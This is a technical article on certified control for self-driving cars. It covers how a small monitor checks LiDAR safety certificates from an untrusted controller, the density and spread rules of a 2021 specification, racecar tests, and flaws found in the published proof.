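# Formal acceptance criteria for safety certificates in autonomous driving

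## What a driving certificate is and what accepting it means

In autonomous driving, a safety certificate is a package of data that a car's main driving software submits with each action it proposes, as evidence that the action is safe. A small separate program, the monitor, checks the package against the acceptance specification, a set of conditions that engineers fixed before the car went on the road. For a certificate about lane position, for example, the specification can require that the two proposed lane lines run parallel and lie a legal lane's width apart. If the package meets the conditions, the action passes to the brakes, throttle and steering; otherwise, the monitor substitutes a safer action, usually braking. Each certificate covers one action at one moment and is unrelated to the approvals that regulators issue for whole vehicles.

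The best-documented design is certified control, a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Toyota Research Institute. *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues) introduced it at a workshop in 2019. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues, 2020) reported versions for obstacle detection and lane following, run on a one-tenth-scale racecar. A 2021 paper of the same title (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues) added formal verification of the obstacle monitor, a mathematical proof that the monitor meets its specification for every input.

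The project started from the difficulty of showing by test driving that a self-driving car is safe. Jackson and colleagues used an estimate in 2021 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is lower than the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven about 20 million miles by then. Its cars have since driven several times that distance, but those miles are evidence only about the software that drove them, so the statistics no longer apply once someone changes the code.

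Proof is the obvious alternative to testing, but it takes a lot of work. The proof for the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years. Driving software also relies on neural networks, which developers use because nobody can specify what output each input should produce.

Engineers of critical systems therefore try to keep the trusted base small, meaning the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. Kang and Jackson (2010) described how to structure a system so that its critical requirements depend on small, reliable subsets of it. The Boeing 777, for example, runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

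A simple backup for a self-driving car's control software does not address the car's main weakness, which is perception. Self-driving cars fail mostly by missing obstacles or misreading lane markings, and seldom by miscalculating a stopping distance. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify the person reliably. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, cite a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, when a car drops out of self-driving mode. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them and may have contributed to another 53%.

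### One control cycle

Certified control leaves perception, planning and the rest of the complex software in one untrusted block, the controller, and requires it to produce a certificate for each action it proposes. In each cycle the sensors take readings, and each sensor unit adds a time stamp and a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of the unit's secret key can produce. The controller interprets the readings, selects an action (which may be to carry on) and assembles the certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, a selection of the signed readings and, where needed, an interpretation of them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the position of the lane lines. The monitor checks the certificate without interpreting the scene itself. It then sends either the proposed action or a replacement to a low-level controller, which turns it into movements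 of the brakes, throttle and steering. The trusted base consists of the sensors, the monitor, the low-level controller and the actuators.

Jackson and colleagues illustrated the cycle in 2019 with a car on a straight highway. The car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The only obstacle is another car 100 m ahead, which the controller has located with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures how far each one travels before it reflects. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

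*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. That gives 100/10 = 10 m at the present speed and 400/10 = 40 m at 20 m/s, so doubling the speed would leave ample room even if the car in front stopped dead. The controller proposes 20 m/s. Its certificate contains the current speed, signed by a unit that times the rotation of the wheels; a few signed LiDAR points from the outline of the car ahead; the claimed clear distance of 100 m; and the proposed speed. The monitor checks that:

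- every time stamp is current, and every signature matches the public key of the unit that sent the reading;
- the claimed distance is no greater than the distance in any of the LiDAR readings;
- a car at the proposed speed could stop within the claimed distance, given the assumed maximum deceleration.

A LiDAR point counts as evidence because light travelled in a straight line to that point and back, so nothing solid blocked the line before it. If a stalled truck stood 30 m ahead instead, the LiDAR would measure 30 m to it, and a claimed distance of 100 m would fail because it exceeds that measurement. An accurate claim of 30 m would fall short of the 40 m that the car needs.

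Points that miss the truck would still pass the 2019 checks, because the checks do not specify where the points must lie. Jackson and colleagues raised this problem with the example of a trailer carrying a pile of pipes. Laser beams that pass through the pipes make the trailer look further away than it is. They suggested requiring more points. Later versions require the points to cover the cross-section of the lane without large gaps.

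The arithmetic also leaves out the distance the car travels while speeding up. Going from 10 to 20 m/s at 2.5 m/s², for instance, takes 60 m, and the 40 m of braking would then use up the whole 100 m. Repeated certification accounts for this distance, because each approval lasts for one cycle and the next certificate has to show enough clear road from the car's new position, with a small margin for the distance covered within a cycle.

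If a check fails, the monitor brakes the car to a stop. It could instead rely on earlier certificates that passed, and Jackson and colleagues thought some latitude might be desirable. But they generally took a failed check to mean that the controller is broken and the car is "driving blind". A later patent application with the same title, by Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues (2021), lists braking, throttle and steering among the possible interventions.

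### Why checking can be simpler than finding

The scheme is useful only if the monitor's task is much easier than the controller's. Many computing problems have this property. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of the idea, gives the example of sorting a list of numbers. A checker must confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input. One pass through the output confirms the order, but matching the output against the input from scratch is about as hard as sorting. If the sorting program also supplies a table of each number's place in the input, a quick pass can confirm the match too. Nobody has to trust the table, because a wrong entry fails the check.

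*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys a published safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof with a short, simple program before running the code. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studied programs that check another program's answers as it runs. It mainly concerned ordinary programs that supply no certificate, as *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) points out. The 2010 paper also explains that certificates help with verification because it may be feasible to formally prove a checker correct when the program it checks is too complicated for such a proof.

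Laser readings have gaps between them, so they can support a claim about the physical world but cannot settle it as a valid proof would. Guajardo and colleagues accept that no guarantee in perception can cover every case. They also state that acceptance must rest on the presence of readings and never on their absence, a rule that shapes the design of certificates. A signature shows that a sensor took a reading, but it cannot show that the controller submitted every reading. A lack of nearby points is therefore not accepted as evidence that a lane is empty, so the controller has to submit points from beyond the required distance, spread across the lane.

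### Why the monitor does no perception of its own

Jackson and colleagues rejected the more conventional design, which they had at first found attractive, of connecting the monitor to the sensors and giving it a basic perception program. In their 2021 account, a monitor should be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor, which Chow and colleagues had called "honest" in 2020, does not intervene when the proposed action is safe. A sensitive monitor, which they had called "sound", intervenes when the action is unsafe, across a wide range of typical conditions.

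A monitor that never lets the car move is trivially sensitive, and one that never intervenes is trivially tolerant. To be both, a monitor must distinguish dangerous scenes from harmless ones, which seems to require perception software too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses radar to detect a car close ahead, but it may brake too late to prevent the collision, so it is not generally sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe distances and right of way, can be both sensitive and tolerant, but it relies on the car's full perception system for its information about the scene.

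Snow makes the difficulty concrete. Flakes near the car reflect laser pulses, so a LiDAR scan in a snowfall contains many points at short range. A monitor could filter them out, but then the filter needs verifying too. A monitor without a filter might brake whenever the share of points within some critical distance reaches a fixed bar. With the bar at 10%, a motorcycle that blocks 8% of the points goes undetected, while a snowfall that returns 15% of them stops the car on an empty road. With the bar at 90%, snow will rarely stop the car, but neither will a vehicle that fills half the view. A single bar works only if every dangerous obstacle blocks a larger share of the points than any harmless snowfall does, and a motorcycle is too narrow for that. (Jackson and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the 90% bar, which makes sense if the percentage is the share of points that must be clear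 before the car may proceed.)

The example rules out a single threshold, but not every simple method. The snow filter in the group's own controller counts each point's neighbours without machine learning, and a patient team might well verify a similar filter. The argument is much stronger for cameras, because finding lane lines or pedestrians in an image generally takes neural networks, and there is no specification to verify them against.

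Certified control leaves snow filtering to the controller, which can use an algorithm of any complexity and omits the flakes from the certificate. The monitor only has to confirm that the remaining points are far enough away and cover the lane densely enough. Except in a white-out, enough beams pass between the flakes for the car to keep going.

Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, considered a faulty or malicious controller when a mailbox 1 m high and 0.25 m wide stands 10 m ahead, inside the stopping distance. Any point on the mailbox is too close for the certificate to pass, and leaving those points out creates a hole that is too wide under a reasonably strict limit on spacing. The design also rejects invented points through a signature check, but the racecar version did not yet sign its LiDAR points.

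The arrangement makes the monitor somewhat less tolerant. If a bug keeps the controller from producing a good certificate, the car will stop even on a clear road, whereas a monitor with its own perception would let it continue. Jackson and colleagues concede this but find it reasonable to halt a car whose code has failed, though less so where halting is itself risky. They still maintain that a certified control monitor can be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive together. Richmond more cautiously describes "a reasonable compromise" between the three, and the monitor's dependence on a working controller supports that wording.

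### The requirement, the specification and the assumptions between them

When a monitor accepts a certificate, a program has checked certain conditions on certain data and found them true. This result alone does not show that the road is clear, and an engineer needs three statements to connect the two.

The requirement, that no obstacle stands within the car's stopping distance, is about the physical world. The acceptance specification is about the certificate alone, and its conditions include that the signatures verify and that no reading is shorter than the claimed distance. The assumptions are about the equipment and surroundings that link the data to the road. In the speed-up example, they include that the LiDAR measures distance correctly, that nobody else holds its secret key, and that the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² on the present surface. This division has a longer history in software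 engineering, and the 2019 paper cites *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000) on reasoning about software together with its environment.

Jackson (2010) had put the relation in symbols in a set of lecture slides. With *S* for the specification, *D* for the assumptions about the domain and *R* for the requirement, a safety argument has to establish two implications:

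code ⇒ *S*

*S* ∧ *D* ⇒ *R*

The upper line is the claim that the code meets the specification, meaning that the monitor accepts a certificate only if it satisfies *S*. Proving this is ordinary program verification and requires no knowledge of cars. The lower line is the claim that the specification implies the requirement, meaning that whenever a certificate satisfies *S* and the assumptions hold, the road is clear to the stated distance. This claim depends on geometry and physics, so work on the monitor's code cannot establish it. Jackson and colleagues gave both arguments for their LiDAR certificate in 2021. Neither argument establishes the assumptions *D*, which engineers have to justify by inspection and measurement.

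Keeping the statements separate lets us identify what went wrong in a given failure. If a programmer reverses the comparison between the claimed distance and the readings, the code fails its specification, no matter how good the geometry is. If the laser points pass through the pipes on the trailer, the monitor has worked as specified, but the specification is too weak to imply the requirement. If ice cuts the available deceleration to 1 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 200 m instead of 40 m. Both proofs remain valid, but the assumption about braking is false. The requirement covers only obstacles already within the stopping distance, so it excludes a boulder that is still rolling down a hillside towards the road.

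Jackson and colleagues write that the blind spots in their LiDAR certificate, such as tall but very thin objects, weaken the safety property without affecting its credibility. This is fair where the specification is too weak, because engineers can restate the requirement to match what the checks establish, for instance that no obstacle larger than the gaps between points is in the way. A false assumption is worse, because on the icy road the certificate doesn't support even the weakened claim, and the monitor's check would not reveal that the assumption is false.

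## Writing the criteria for a clear path ahead

The LiDAR certificate from the MIT project supports a single action, continuing ahead in the lane at the present speed. Richmond notes that other actions would need different evidence. Finding the lane is a separate problem with its own certificate. Before a program can check that no obstacle stands within the stopping distance, engineers have to turn that requirement into a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of the data in a certificate. They must decide which distance applies, what counts as evidence, how large an obstacle the evidence must exclude, and how closely spaced the readings must be.

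The distance is calculated from the speed. The racecar could not measure its speed accurately enough, so Jackson and colleagues made the cautious assumption that it was always travelling at its maximum speed.

The requirement also treats everything ahead as stationary. At 70 mph the stopping distance is about 96 m, but a driver who keeps a two-second gap is about 63 m behind the next car. A monitor that strictly enforced the requirement would therefore brake in ordinary motorway traffic. Guajardo and colleagues later dealt with this by calculating a relative stopping distance from the velocities of the car and the object ahead.

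### What counts as evidence

A few points can mislead, as with the trailer of pipes, so Richmond's certificate has to contain points from across the whole cross-section of the lane. An obstacle can then only be between the beams. After the signature check, the monitor applies three geometric criteria: every point must lie beyond the stopping distance, the points must extend to the edges of the lane, and the gaps between them must be small.

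A laser pulse produces a point only if it hits something. On an open road, many pulses hit nothing within range, so the controller has no points to submit for those directions. Guajardo and colleagues require the certificate to represent such areas, including the sky, as points at infinite distance. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that acceptance must never rest on the absence of readings, because a missing reflection then counts as evidence of empty space.

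The inference is sound only if every solid surface within range sends back a detectable reflection. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which applies LiDAR checks to air taxis, states this assumption explicitly and takes the range from the sensor's specifications. For a car, engineers have to justify this assumption separately, along with the others about equipment.

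### Choosing a definition of density

Richmond considered several ways to define "dense enough". One was to draw a grid of circles over the lane's cross-section and require at least one point in each circle. Another did the same with a grid of cells, and a variant shifted every other row sideways. In all of these, the controller chooses where in each circle or cell its point lies, and a faulty controller may choose badly. Richmond's drawing of the worst case for circles shows holes larger than the circles. With square cells, an obstacle almost twice as wide and high as a cell can fit between the points.

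Richmond dropped these definitions because they set the same standard horizontally and vertically, while the racecar's scanner, a Velodyne VLP-16, takes readings that are much farther apart vertically than horizontally. Its 16 vertically stacked lasers sweep around to give 16 rows of readings. According to the manufacturer's data sheet, Velodyne Lidar's *Puck* (2019), the rows are 2° apart and the readings within a row are 0.1° to 0.4° apart. At a distance of 3.7 m, the rows are about 13 cm apart, while neighbouring readings in a row are only 0.6 to 2.6 cm apart.

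A square cell at that distance would have to be at least 13 cm high to always contain part of a row. It would then also be 13 cm wide, and the grid would exclude only obstacles about 26 cm across. Smaller cells would exclude smaller obstacles, but many of those cells would fall between rows and stay empty, so every certificate would fail.

Richmond therefore wrote separate rules for the two directions. Vertically, the certificate had to include points from every scan row that fell within the lane. Horizontally, no gap between neighbouring points could exceed a fixed maximum. These rules use the scanner's fine horizontal resolution without requiring vertical detail that it cannot supply.

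Richmond also considered an interactive check, in which the monitor would query the controller about suspicious regions, but saw no clear advantage to justify the time the exchange would take. Guajardo and colleagues later returned to one point per cell for a certificate that divides the scene into objects. Cells much taller than they are wide would meet Richmond's objection to grids.

### The 2021 specification

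Jackson and colleagues turned these ideas into an exact specification in 2021. It gives each LiDAR point three coordinates in metres, measured from the centre of the scanner: *fb* (forward), *rl* (to the right) and *ud* (up). *fb* is negative for points behind the scanner, *rl* for points to its left and *ud* for points below it. The controller arranges the points in rows from top to bottom, and from left to right within each row. The table gives a short symbol for each of the paper's parameters.

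| Symbol | Name in the paper | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | min_forward_dist | smallest acceptable forward distance, set to the stopping distance |
| *left*, *right* | lane_left, lane_right | edges of the lane at distance *d* |
| *top*, *bottom* | lane_up, lane_down | heights between which the rows must extend |
| *gap* | max_rl_diff | largest horizontal gap between neighbouring points in a row |
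| *step* | max_ud_diff | largest vertical distance between neighbouring rows |
| *dev* | max_row_dev | largest vertical distance of a point from its row's stated height |
| *h*(*i*) | row_heights | stated height of row *i* |
| *p*(*i*, *j*) | rows | point *j* in row *i* |

The points reflect from surfaces at many different distances, so the monitor first projects them onto an upright plane that crosses the road at distance *d*. The projection of a point *p* has the horizontal position *x* and the height *y*:

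*x*(*p*) = *rl*(*p*) × *d* / *fb*(*p*)

*y*(*p*) = *ud*(*p*) × *d* / *fb*(*p*)

The monitor accepts the certificate only if all six of these rules hold:

- Minimum forward distance: *fb*(*p*(*i*, *j*)) ≥ *d* for every point.
- Row-height conformance: |*y*(*p*(*i*, *j*)) − *h*(*i*)| ≤ *dev* for every point, so the points in a row stay close to its stated height.
- Row separation: |*h*(*i*) − *h*(*i*+1)| ≤ *step* for every pair of neighbouring rows.
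- Horizontal density: |*x*(*p*(*i*, *j*)) − *x*(*p*(*i*, *j*+1))| ≤ *gap* for every pair of neighbouring points in a row.
- Horizontal spread: in every row, *x* ≤ *left* for the first point and *x* ≥ *right* for the last.
- Vertical spread: *h* ≥ *top* for the first row and *h* ≤ *bottom* for the last.

The projection is needed because an obstacle has to fit between two laser beams, regardless of how far apart those beams end. If *d* is 10 m, a point 20 m ahead and 2 m to the right projects to 1 m right of centre. So does a point 40 m ahead and 4 m to the right, because both lie on the same line from the scanner. The distance between two projected points therefore depends on how far the scanner turned between readings. A flat plane distorts this slightly, since equal turns produce points that are further apart towards the edges. At the edge of a 12-foot lane 10 m ahead, the difference is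 about 3%, and Richmond suggests allowing for it with a slightly larger *gap*.

An obstacle nearer than the plane covers a patch of the plane larger than itself, so an obstacle of a given size is hardest to detect at the full stopping distance. Because the beams spread out from a single scanner, they span the lane's whole width only at distance *d*, and half the width at half that distance. An earlier certificate, from when the car was further back, would have included a stationary object at the edge of the lane, but might not have included someone who steps into the lane close to the car.

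According to Jackson and colleagues, the rules are meant to establish that, within the lane area, no obstacle closer than *d* is both wider than *gap* and taller than *step* + *dev*. They support this with a proof, but it is incomplete.

The controller must sort the points and supply the row heights, which simplifies the monitor's code. In the first version, the monitor had to sort the points and keep track of the highest and lowest point in each row.

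The published rules do not require exactly one stated height for each row of points. A controller could therefore submit no points and two heights, one equal to *top* and the other to *bottom*. The heights would satisfy the vertical-spread rule, and the rules about points would hold trivially. The row-separation rule would compare nothing, because it counts rows of points and there are none. Requiring the lists of heights and rows to have the same length would fix this, since each height would then need a row of points that spans the lane.

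The monitor also needs its own source for the limits. The paper lists *gap*, *step* and *dev* among the parameters of the certificate, but a controller that could set *gap* to 10 m could hide almost anything. Richmond's racecar code had the minimum distance and lane size built in. For a full-sized car, Richmond proposed taking the width from US highway standards and the height from standard vehicle heights.

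### What size of obstacle the rules exclude

One setting of the horizontal limit in Richmond rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or at least 90 cm wide at 96 m. Both widths correspond to an angle of about 0.54° as seen from the scanner. According to Richmond, this setting would rule out a car in the lane ahead, but not a motorcycle.

A smaller *gap* would exclude narrower obstacles but make the certificate larger. Excluding a motorcycle 60 cm wide at 96 m, for instance, would need readings no more than about 0.36° apart, which the scanner can achieve. An obstacle 3.5 cm wide at the same distance would need readings about 0.02° apart, roughly five times finer than the scanner's best resolution. Richmond concludes that a production system should require denser points at higher speeds, because the stopping distance is longer and an obstacle of the same size looks smaller from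 further away.

These figures cover only width, and the scanner's vertical resolution is much worse. Rows 2° apart are about 3.35 m apart at 96 m, more than twice the height of an ordinary car. For any certificate to pass at that distance, engineers would have to set *step* to at least 3.35 m, and a car could then stand between two rows without touching either. One of the rows might still hit the car, depending on how high the scanner is mounted, but the rules do not guarantee it. So with the racecar's scanner, the claim that the setting rules out a car at 96 m holds only for the car's width.

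With the same geometry, the claim would hold in both directions up to about 20 m/s, or roughly 45 mph. A car 1.5 m tall fills the 2° between rows out to about 43 m, and a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from that speed. Above it, a car at the stopping distance could fit between two rows and return no reading. The data sheet recommends the device for "lower speed autonomous vehicle" applications.

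Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, work in this direction from the start, beginning with the obstacle and ending with the speed. Their method uses no certificate. They analyse Depth Clustering, an existing LiDAR algorithm without neural networks, to establish which obstacles it always detects under stated conditions. In a simplified form, their result is

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

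where *y* is now the height of the obstacle, *x* is its distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the LiDAR. Suppose that a safety standard requires cars to detect everything at least 10 cm tall, and that road rules forbid any lower vehicle or structure. The formula then gives the greatest distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect a 10 cm obstacle, and the car's braking ability turns that distance into a maximum speed.

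*Perception Simplex* (2022) uses the same kind of model and also covers obstacles that hang above the ground. It makes sense for acceptance criteria, too, to start with the size of obstacle a car must detect and then derive the allowed gaps between laser points. A regulator can debate whether a car may miss a 10 cm object, but a limit on the gaps is hard to judge until someone has worked out what could fit through them.

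### Trying to hide a mailbox

Richmond's mailbox shows how the rules work together. It is 1 m high, 0.25 m wide and 10 m ahead of the car. Suppose the stopping distance is 12 m and *gap* is 11 cm, which matches the 0.54° setting at 12 m. The scanner's rows are about 42 cm apart on the plane, so let *step* be 45 cm. The table lists what a controller could submit to justify continuing at the same speed.

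| What the controller submits | Rule that fails |
|---|---|
| All the points on the mailbox | Minimum forward distance, because the points are only 10 m away |
| Some of the points on the mailbox | Minimum forward distance, for the same reason |
| None of the points on the mailbox, but the rest of every row | Horizontal density, because the mailbox leaves a 30 cm gap on the plane |
| Rows that stop before they reach the mailbox | Horizontal spread |
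| Only the rows that pass above or below the mailbox | Row separation, or vertical spread if the missing rows are the lowest ones |

Richmond discusses the first four cases. The last is an extra case that the 2021 rules also block. The mailbox crosses at least two scan rows, and leaving out two neighbouring rows opens a vertical gap of about 1.26 m, far more than 45 cm.

Richmond describes the distance check in two ways. In the mailbox example, a point that is too close makes the certificate fail, as it does in the 2021 specification. Elsewhere in the thesis, the monitor ignores such points. In the mailbox example, the certificate fails either way, because ignoring the mailbox's points leaves the 30 cm gap.

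The example depends on the mailbox being large compared with the gaps. At 96 m, the same setting allows gaps of 90 cm, so an object 25 cm wide would fit inside one, and the controller could leave it out without breaking any rule.

### The racecar tests

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on the one-tenth-scale racecar. To imitate snow, they dropped paper confetti in front of the car, with enough room before the next real obstacle. The controller identified the points on the confetti as snow and left them out. The remaining points covered the lane densely enough for the monitor to accept the certificate.

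In the second test, the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles as snow. They used plastic cables to represent fallen tree branches. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, describes the cables as dangling in front of the car. The controller left the points on the cables out of its certificate, which created a horizontal gap wider than the limit, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

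A real controller could easily make this mistake. Richmond's first snow filter judged each point by its distance from its nearest neighbours, so it tended to discard distant points, which are naturally further apart. The replacement counted the neighbours within a radius that grows with distance, but it still depended on two settings, the scale of the radius and the minimum number of neighbours. Richmond tuned both on artificial scans, and admits that this was unsatisfying and that even a sophisticated controller may get them wrong.

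The confetti test is evidence that the monitor is tolerant, because it did not intervene when the way was clear, and the cable test is evidence that it is sensitive. (The 2021 paper swaps these two labels, which does not fit its own definitions.) But the evidence is thin. Richmond describes the experiments as "two data points" on either side of the boundary between accepting and rejecting, and neither account gives an error rate. The tests also used the earlier version of the monitor that sorted the points itself, though Jackson and colleagues regard the two versions as functionally indistinguishable.

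In *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing*, Wang (2020) reports further trials of the project's monitors on the car and in simulation, and describes them as successful in "simple scenarios". The project page also mentions successful tests of the LiDAR monitor in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The snow filter may have mattered less to these results than the density rule. When Richmond's controller trims a certificate to its final size, it drops every point that is too close to the car, regardless of what object the point belongs to. A controller with this step but no snow filter should have received the same two verdicts, because confetti leaves small, scattered holes in the data, while a cable leaves a hole wider than the limit.

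This further weakens snow as an argument against giving the monitor its own access to the scanner. A monitor with the full scan could drop the nearby points itself and apply the same density rule with little extra code.

### Obstacles that the rules cannot tell apart or can miss

The certificate records an obstacle's shape and size but not what the obstacle is. A paper bag can block the same beams as a falling rock, and the monitor will reject the certificate in both cases.

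Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid collisions without knowing which obstacle is which, because it only has to stay out of the whole area that obstacles occupy. They also list four fatal crashes of automated vehicles. In three of them the software did not detect the obstacle, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian because its classifications were unstable and had low confidence. Treating every large enough object as solid avoids that kind of error, but the car will sometimes brake hard for harmless objects such as a paper bag.

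The opposite confusion is more dangerous. Richmond points out that a shower of small stones may look just like snow, and then the monitor lets the car continue. Several scans in a row might help, because a rock falls fast and keeps its shape while a bag flutters. But the monitor stores nothing from earlier certificates, so that it stays simple enough to verify. Richmond suggests that the controller could add evidence from earlier scans to the certificate.

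The rules exclude only obstacles that are both wide enough and tall enough, so thin objects can go undetected. At the 0.54° setting, a metal pole 5 cm across and of any height can fit between neighbouring points at distances of about 5 m or more. Engineers can reduce *gap* to detect more poles, down to the limit of the scanner's horizontal resolution.

Thin horizontal objects, such as the arm of a parking barrier, are harder to deal with because the scanner's rows are at fixed angles. An arm 10 cm thick can lie between two rows once it is about 3 m away. It then returns no readings, so no rule about the certificate could reveal it.

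The monitor can miss slanted objects even when they are large overall. A leaning pole may extend across much of the lane, but it blocks only a narrow part of each scan row, and the monitor checks each row's horizontal gaps separately. Richmond's worst case is an obstacle shaped like a staircase, with its steps placed so that each row meets only a narrow part of it. The 2021 requirement refers to an obstacle's horizontal and vertical dimensions, so it would seem to cover such a shape. However, the rules can exclude only obstacles that contain a solid upright rectangle larger than the permitted gaps in both directions. Scanners with more rows, or with rows that change angle from one scan to the next, would shrink that rectangle.

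## Proving that an accepted certificate means a clear path

The LiDAR rules are useful only if the road is clear whenever a certificate satisfies them. Jackson and colleagues require that no obstacle closer than *d* in the lane rectangle be both wider than *gap* and taller than *step* + *dev*.

The proof first shows that an obstacle that large would have to overlap at least one of the submitted points. This step uses a lemma about points on a line (a lemma is a smaller result that the main proof uses). The laser beam that produced the overlapped point would have hit the obstacle, so the scanner would have measured a distance shorter than *d*, and the certificate would have failed the minimum-distance rule.

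The lemma is correct, but the printed rules do not quite imply the requirement because of gaps that the paper does not discuss. Each gap can be repaired, usually in a line or two.

### The line segment lemma

Suppose that posts stand along a fence line, never more than 10 cm apart, from one end to the other. A box 11 cm wide cannot then sit on the line without touching a post. The lemma makes this exact. It concerns *n* points on a line, at positions *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, and a distance δ. It assumes that:

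- the first point is within δ of the left edge: |*x*₁ − *left*| ≤ δ;
- the last point is within δ of the right edge: |*x*ₙ − *right*| ≤ δ;
- neighbouring points in the list are at most δ apart.

The conclusion is that every segment longer than δ between the two edges contains at least one of the points.

To prove this, take a segment from *s* to *t*, with *left* < *s*, *t* < *right* and *t* − *s* > δ. Suppose the segment contains no point, so every point lies to the left of *s* or to the right of *t*.

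1. The first point is at most *left* + δ, which is less than *s* + δ and therefore less than *t*. It cannot lie to the right of *t*, so it lies to the left of *s*.
2. The last point is at least *right* − δ, which is more than *t* − δ and therefore more than *s*. It must lie to the right of *t*.
3. The list starts on one side of the segment and ends on the other, so somewhere in it two neighbouring points lie on opposite sides.
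4. Those neighbours are more than *t* − *s* apart, and so more than δ apart, which contradicts the third assumption.

The proof works for any number of points, and the points do not even have to be in order from left to right.

The lemma's assumptions about the end points do not match the horizontal-spread rule. The rule requires the first point to be at or beyond the left edge (*x*₁ ≤ *left*) and sets no limit on how far beyond. If *gap* is 10 cm and a row starts 2 m outside the lane, the row passes the rule but breaks the lemma's assumption, so the lemma as stated does not apply to it. (The paper's informal description of the spread check agrees with the lemma instead of the printed rule.)

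The conclusion still holds because the proof above uses only half of each assumption about the ends, namely *x*₁ ≤ *left* + δ and *x*ₙ ≥ *right* − δ. Any row that reaches or passes both edges satisfies these conditions.

The mismatch also shows that the printed rule is stricter than necessary. The controller that Richmond describes discards every point outside the lane rectangle, so its first point usually falls slightly inside the left edge, and the printed rule would reject such a row. Engineers could relax the rule to *x*₁ ≤ *left* + *gap* and *x*ₙ ≥ *right* − *gap*, and the same proof would still hold.

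### What the solver checked

Jackson and colleagues also checked the lemma with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. They gave Z3 the lemma's assumptions together with the opposite of its conclusion, so any solution would have been a counterexample. They ran the search separately for every number of points from 3 to 99 and found none.

The proof above removes the upper limit. This matters a little in practice, because a 12-foot (3.66 m) lane seen from 10 m away spans about 21°, so a scanner that takes a reading every 0.1° would put about 200 points in each row.

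A more serious limitation is that the published Z3 script covers only the lemma, which is about a single line. According to the paper's main text, Z3 checked the argument from the certificate's properties to the safety requirement. But the script contains no rows, stated heights, projection or obstacle, so it could not have revealed a mistake in how the lemma applies to the lane.

A search over the full set of rules would have been more useful, even if limited to tiny certificates. One of the counterexamples below has only two rows of three points, and another has no points.

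*Automatic Certification of the Active Corner Method for Collision Avoidance* (Kheterpal, Slagel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar gap between a proof on paper and a working program. The active corner method determines whether a moving polygon, such as a rectangle around an aircraft, will hit a fixed point. It follows the two corners that stick out furthest on either side of the direction of travel, instead of testing every position along the path.

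Checking only the paths of the corners can miss a collision. In the running example, a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high moves with its centre on the parabola *y* = *x*². An obstacle at (0, −0.9) lies inside the rectangle when the centre reaches the bottom of the curve, yet it is below the paths of all four corners, so a test that used only those paths would miss this collision. The method therefore also checks the rectangle itself at the places where the outermost corners change.

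For each path, software by Kheterpal and colleagues generates a proof that covers the whole statement, including those places, and the proof checker PVS verifies it. The proofs so far cover only rectangles that do not rotate. A machine-checked proof about the corner paths alone would have been valid but would still have missed the obstacle at the bottom of the curve. The Z3 check of the lemma has the same weakness.

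### From a line to a lane

Suppose the outline of an obstacle in the lane, projected onto the plane at distance *d*, contains an upright rectangle of width *W* and height *H*. To prove that a submitted point falls inside the rectangle, we need to find a row of points that crosses it and apply the lemma along that row, with δ equal to *gap*. If *W* is greater than *gap*, the row has a point inside the rectangle.

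The published sum is wrong in the step that finds the row. The points in a row can lie up to *dev* above or below the row's stated height. A row is certain to cross the rectangle only if its stated height is at least *dev* below the rectangle's top edge and at least *dev* above its bottom edge. This leaves a band of height *H* − 2*dev*. Applied to the stated heights, with δ equal to *step*, the lemma guarantees a row in that band only if

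*H* > *step* + 2*dev*

The requirement has *step* + *dev*, which counts the deviation once although it can occur both above and below the obstacle.

For example, let *step* be 0.40 m and *dev* 0.05 m, so the requirement is meant to exclude obstacles taller than 0.45 m. Two neighbouring rows have stated heights of 0.60 m and 1.00 m, but every point in the lower row is at 0.55 m and every point in the upper row is at 1.05 m. Both rows satisfy the rules, yet an object 0.48 m tall fits between them, even if it stretches across the whole lane.

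Rows do bend outwards in this way on a real scanner, because a beam tilted upwards rises towards the edges of the plane as the scanner turns, and a beam tilted downwards falls. For rows 1° above and below the horizontal, the effect at the edge of a lane 10 m ahead is only about 3 mm. A controller that states the wrong heights can do more harm, because its error can be as large as *dev* in both rows.

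Engineers can fix this by changing the requirement to *step* + 2*dev* or by reducing *step* by *dev*. In the example, a *step* of 0.35 m would restore the promised 0.45 m, provided the scanner's rows are close enough together to meet the smaller *step*.

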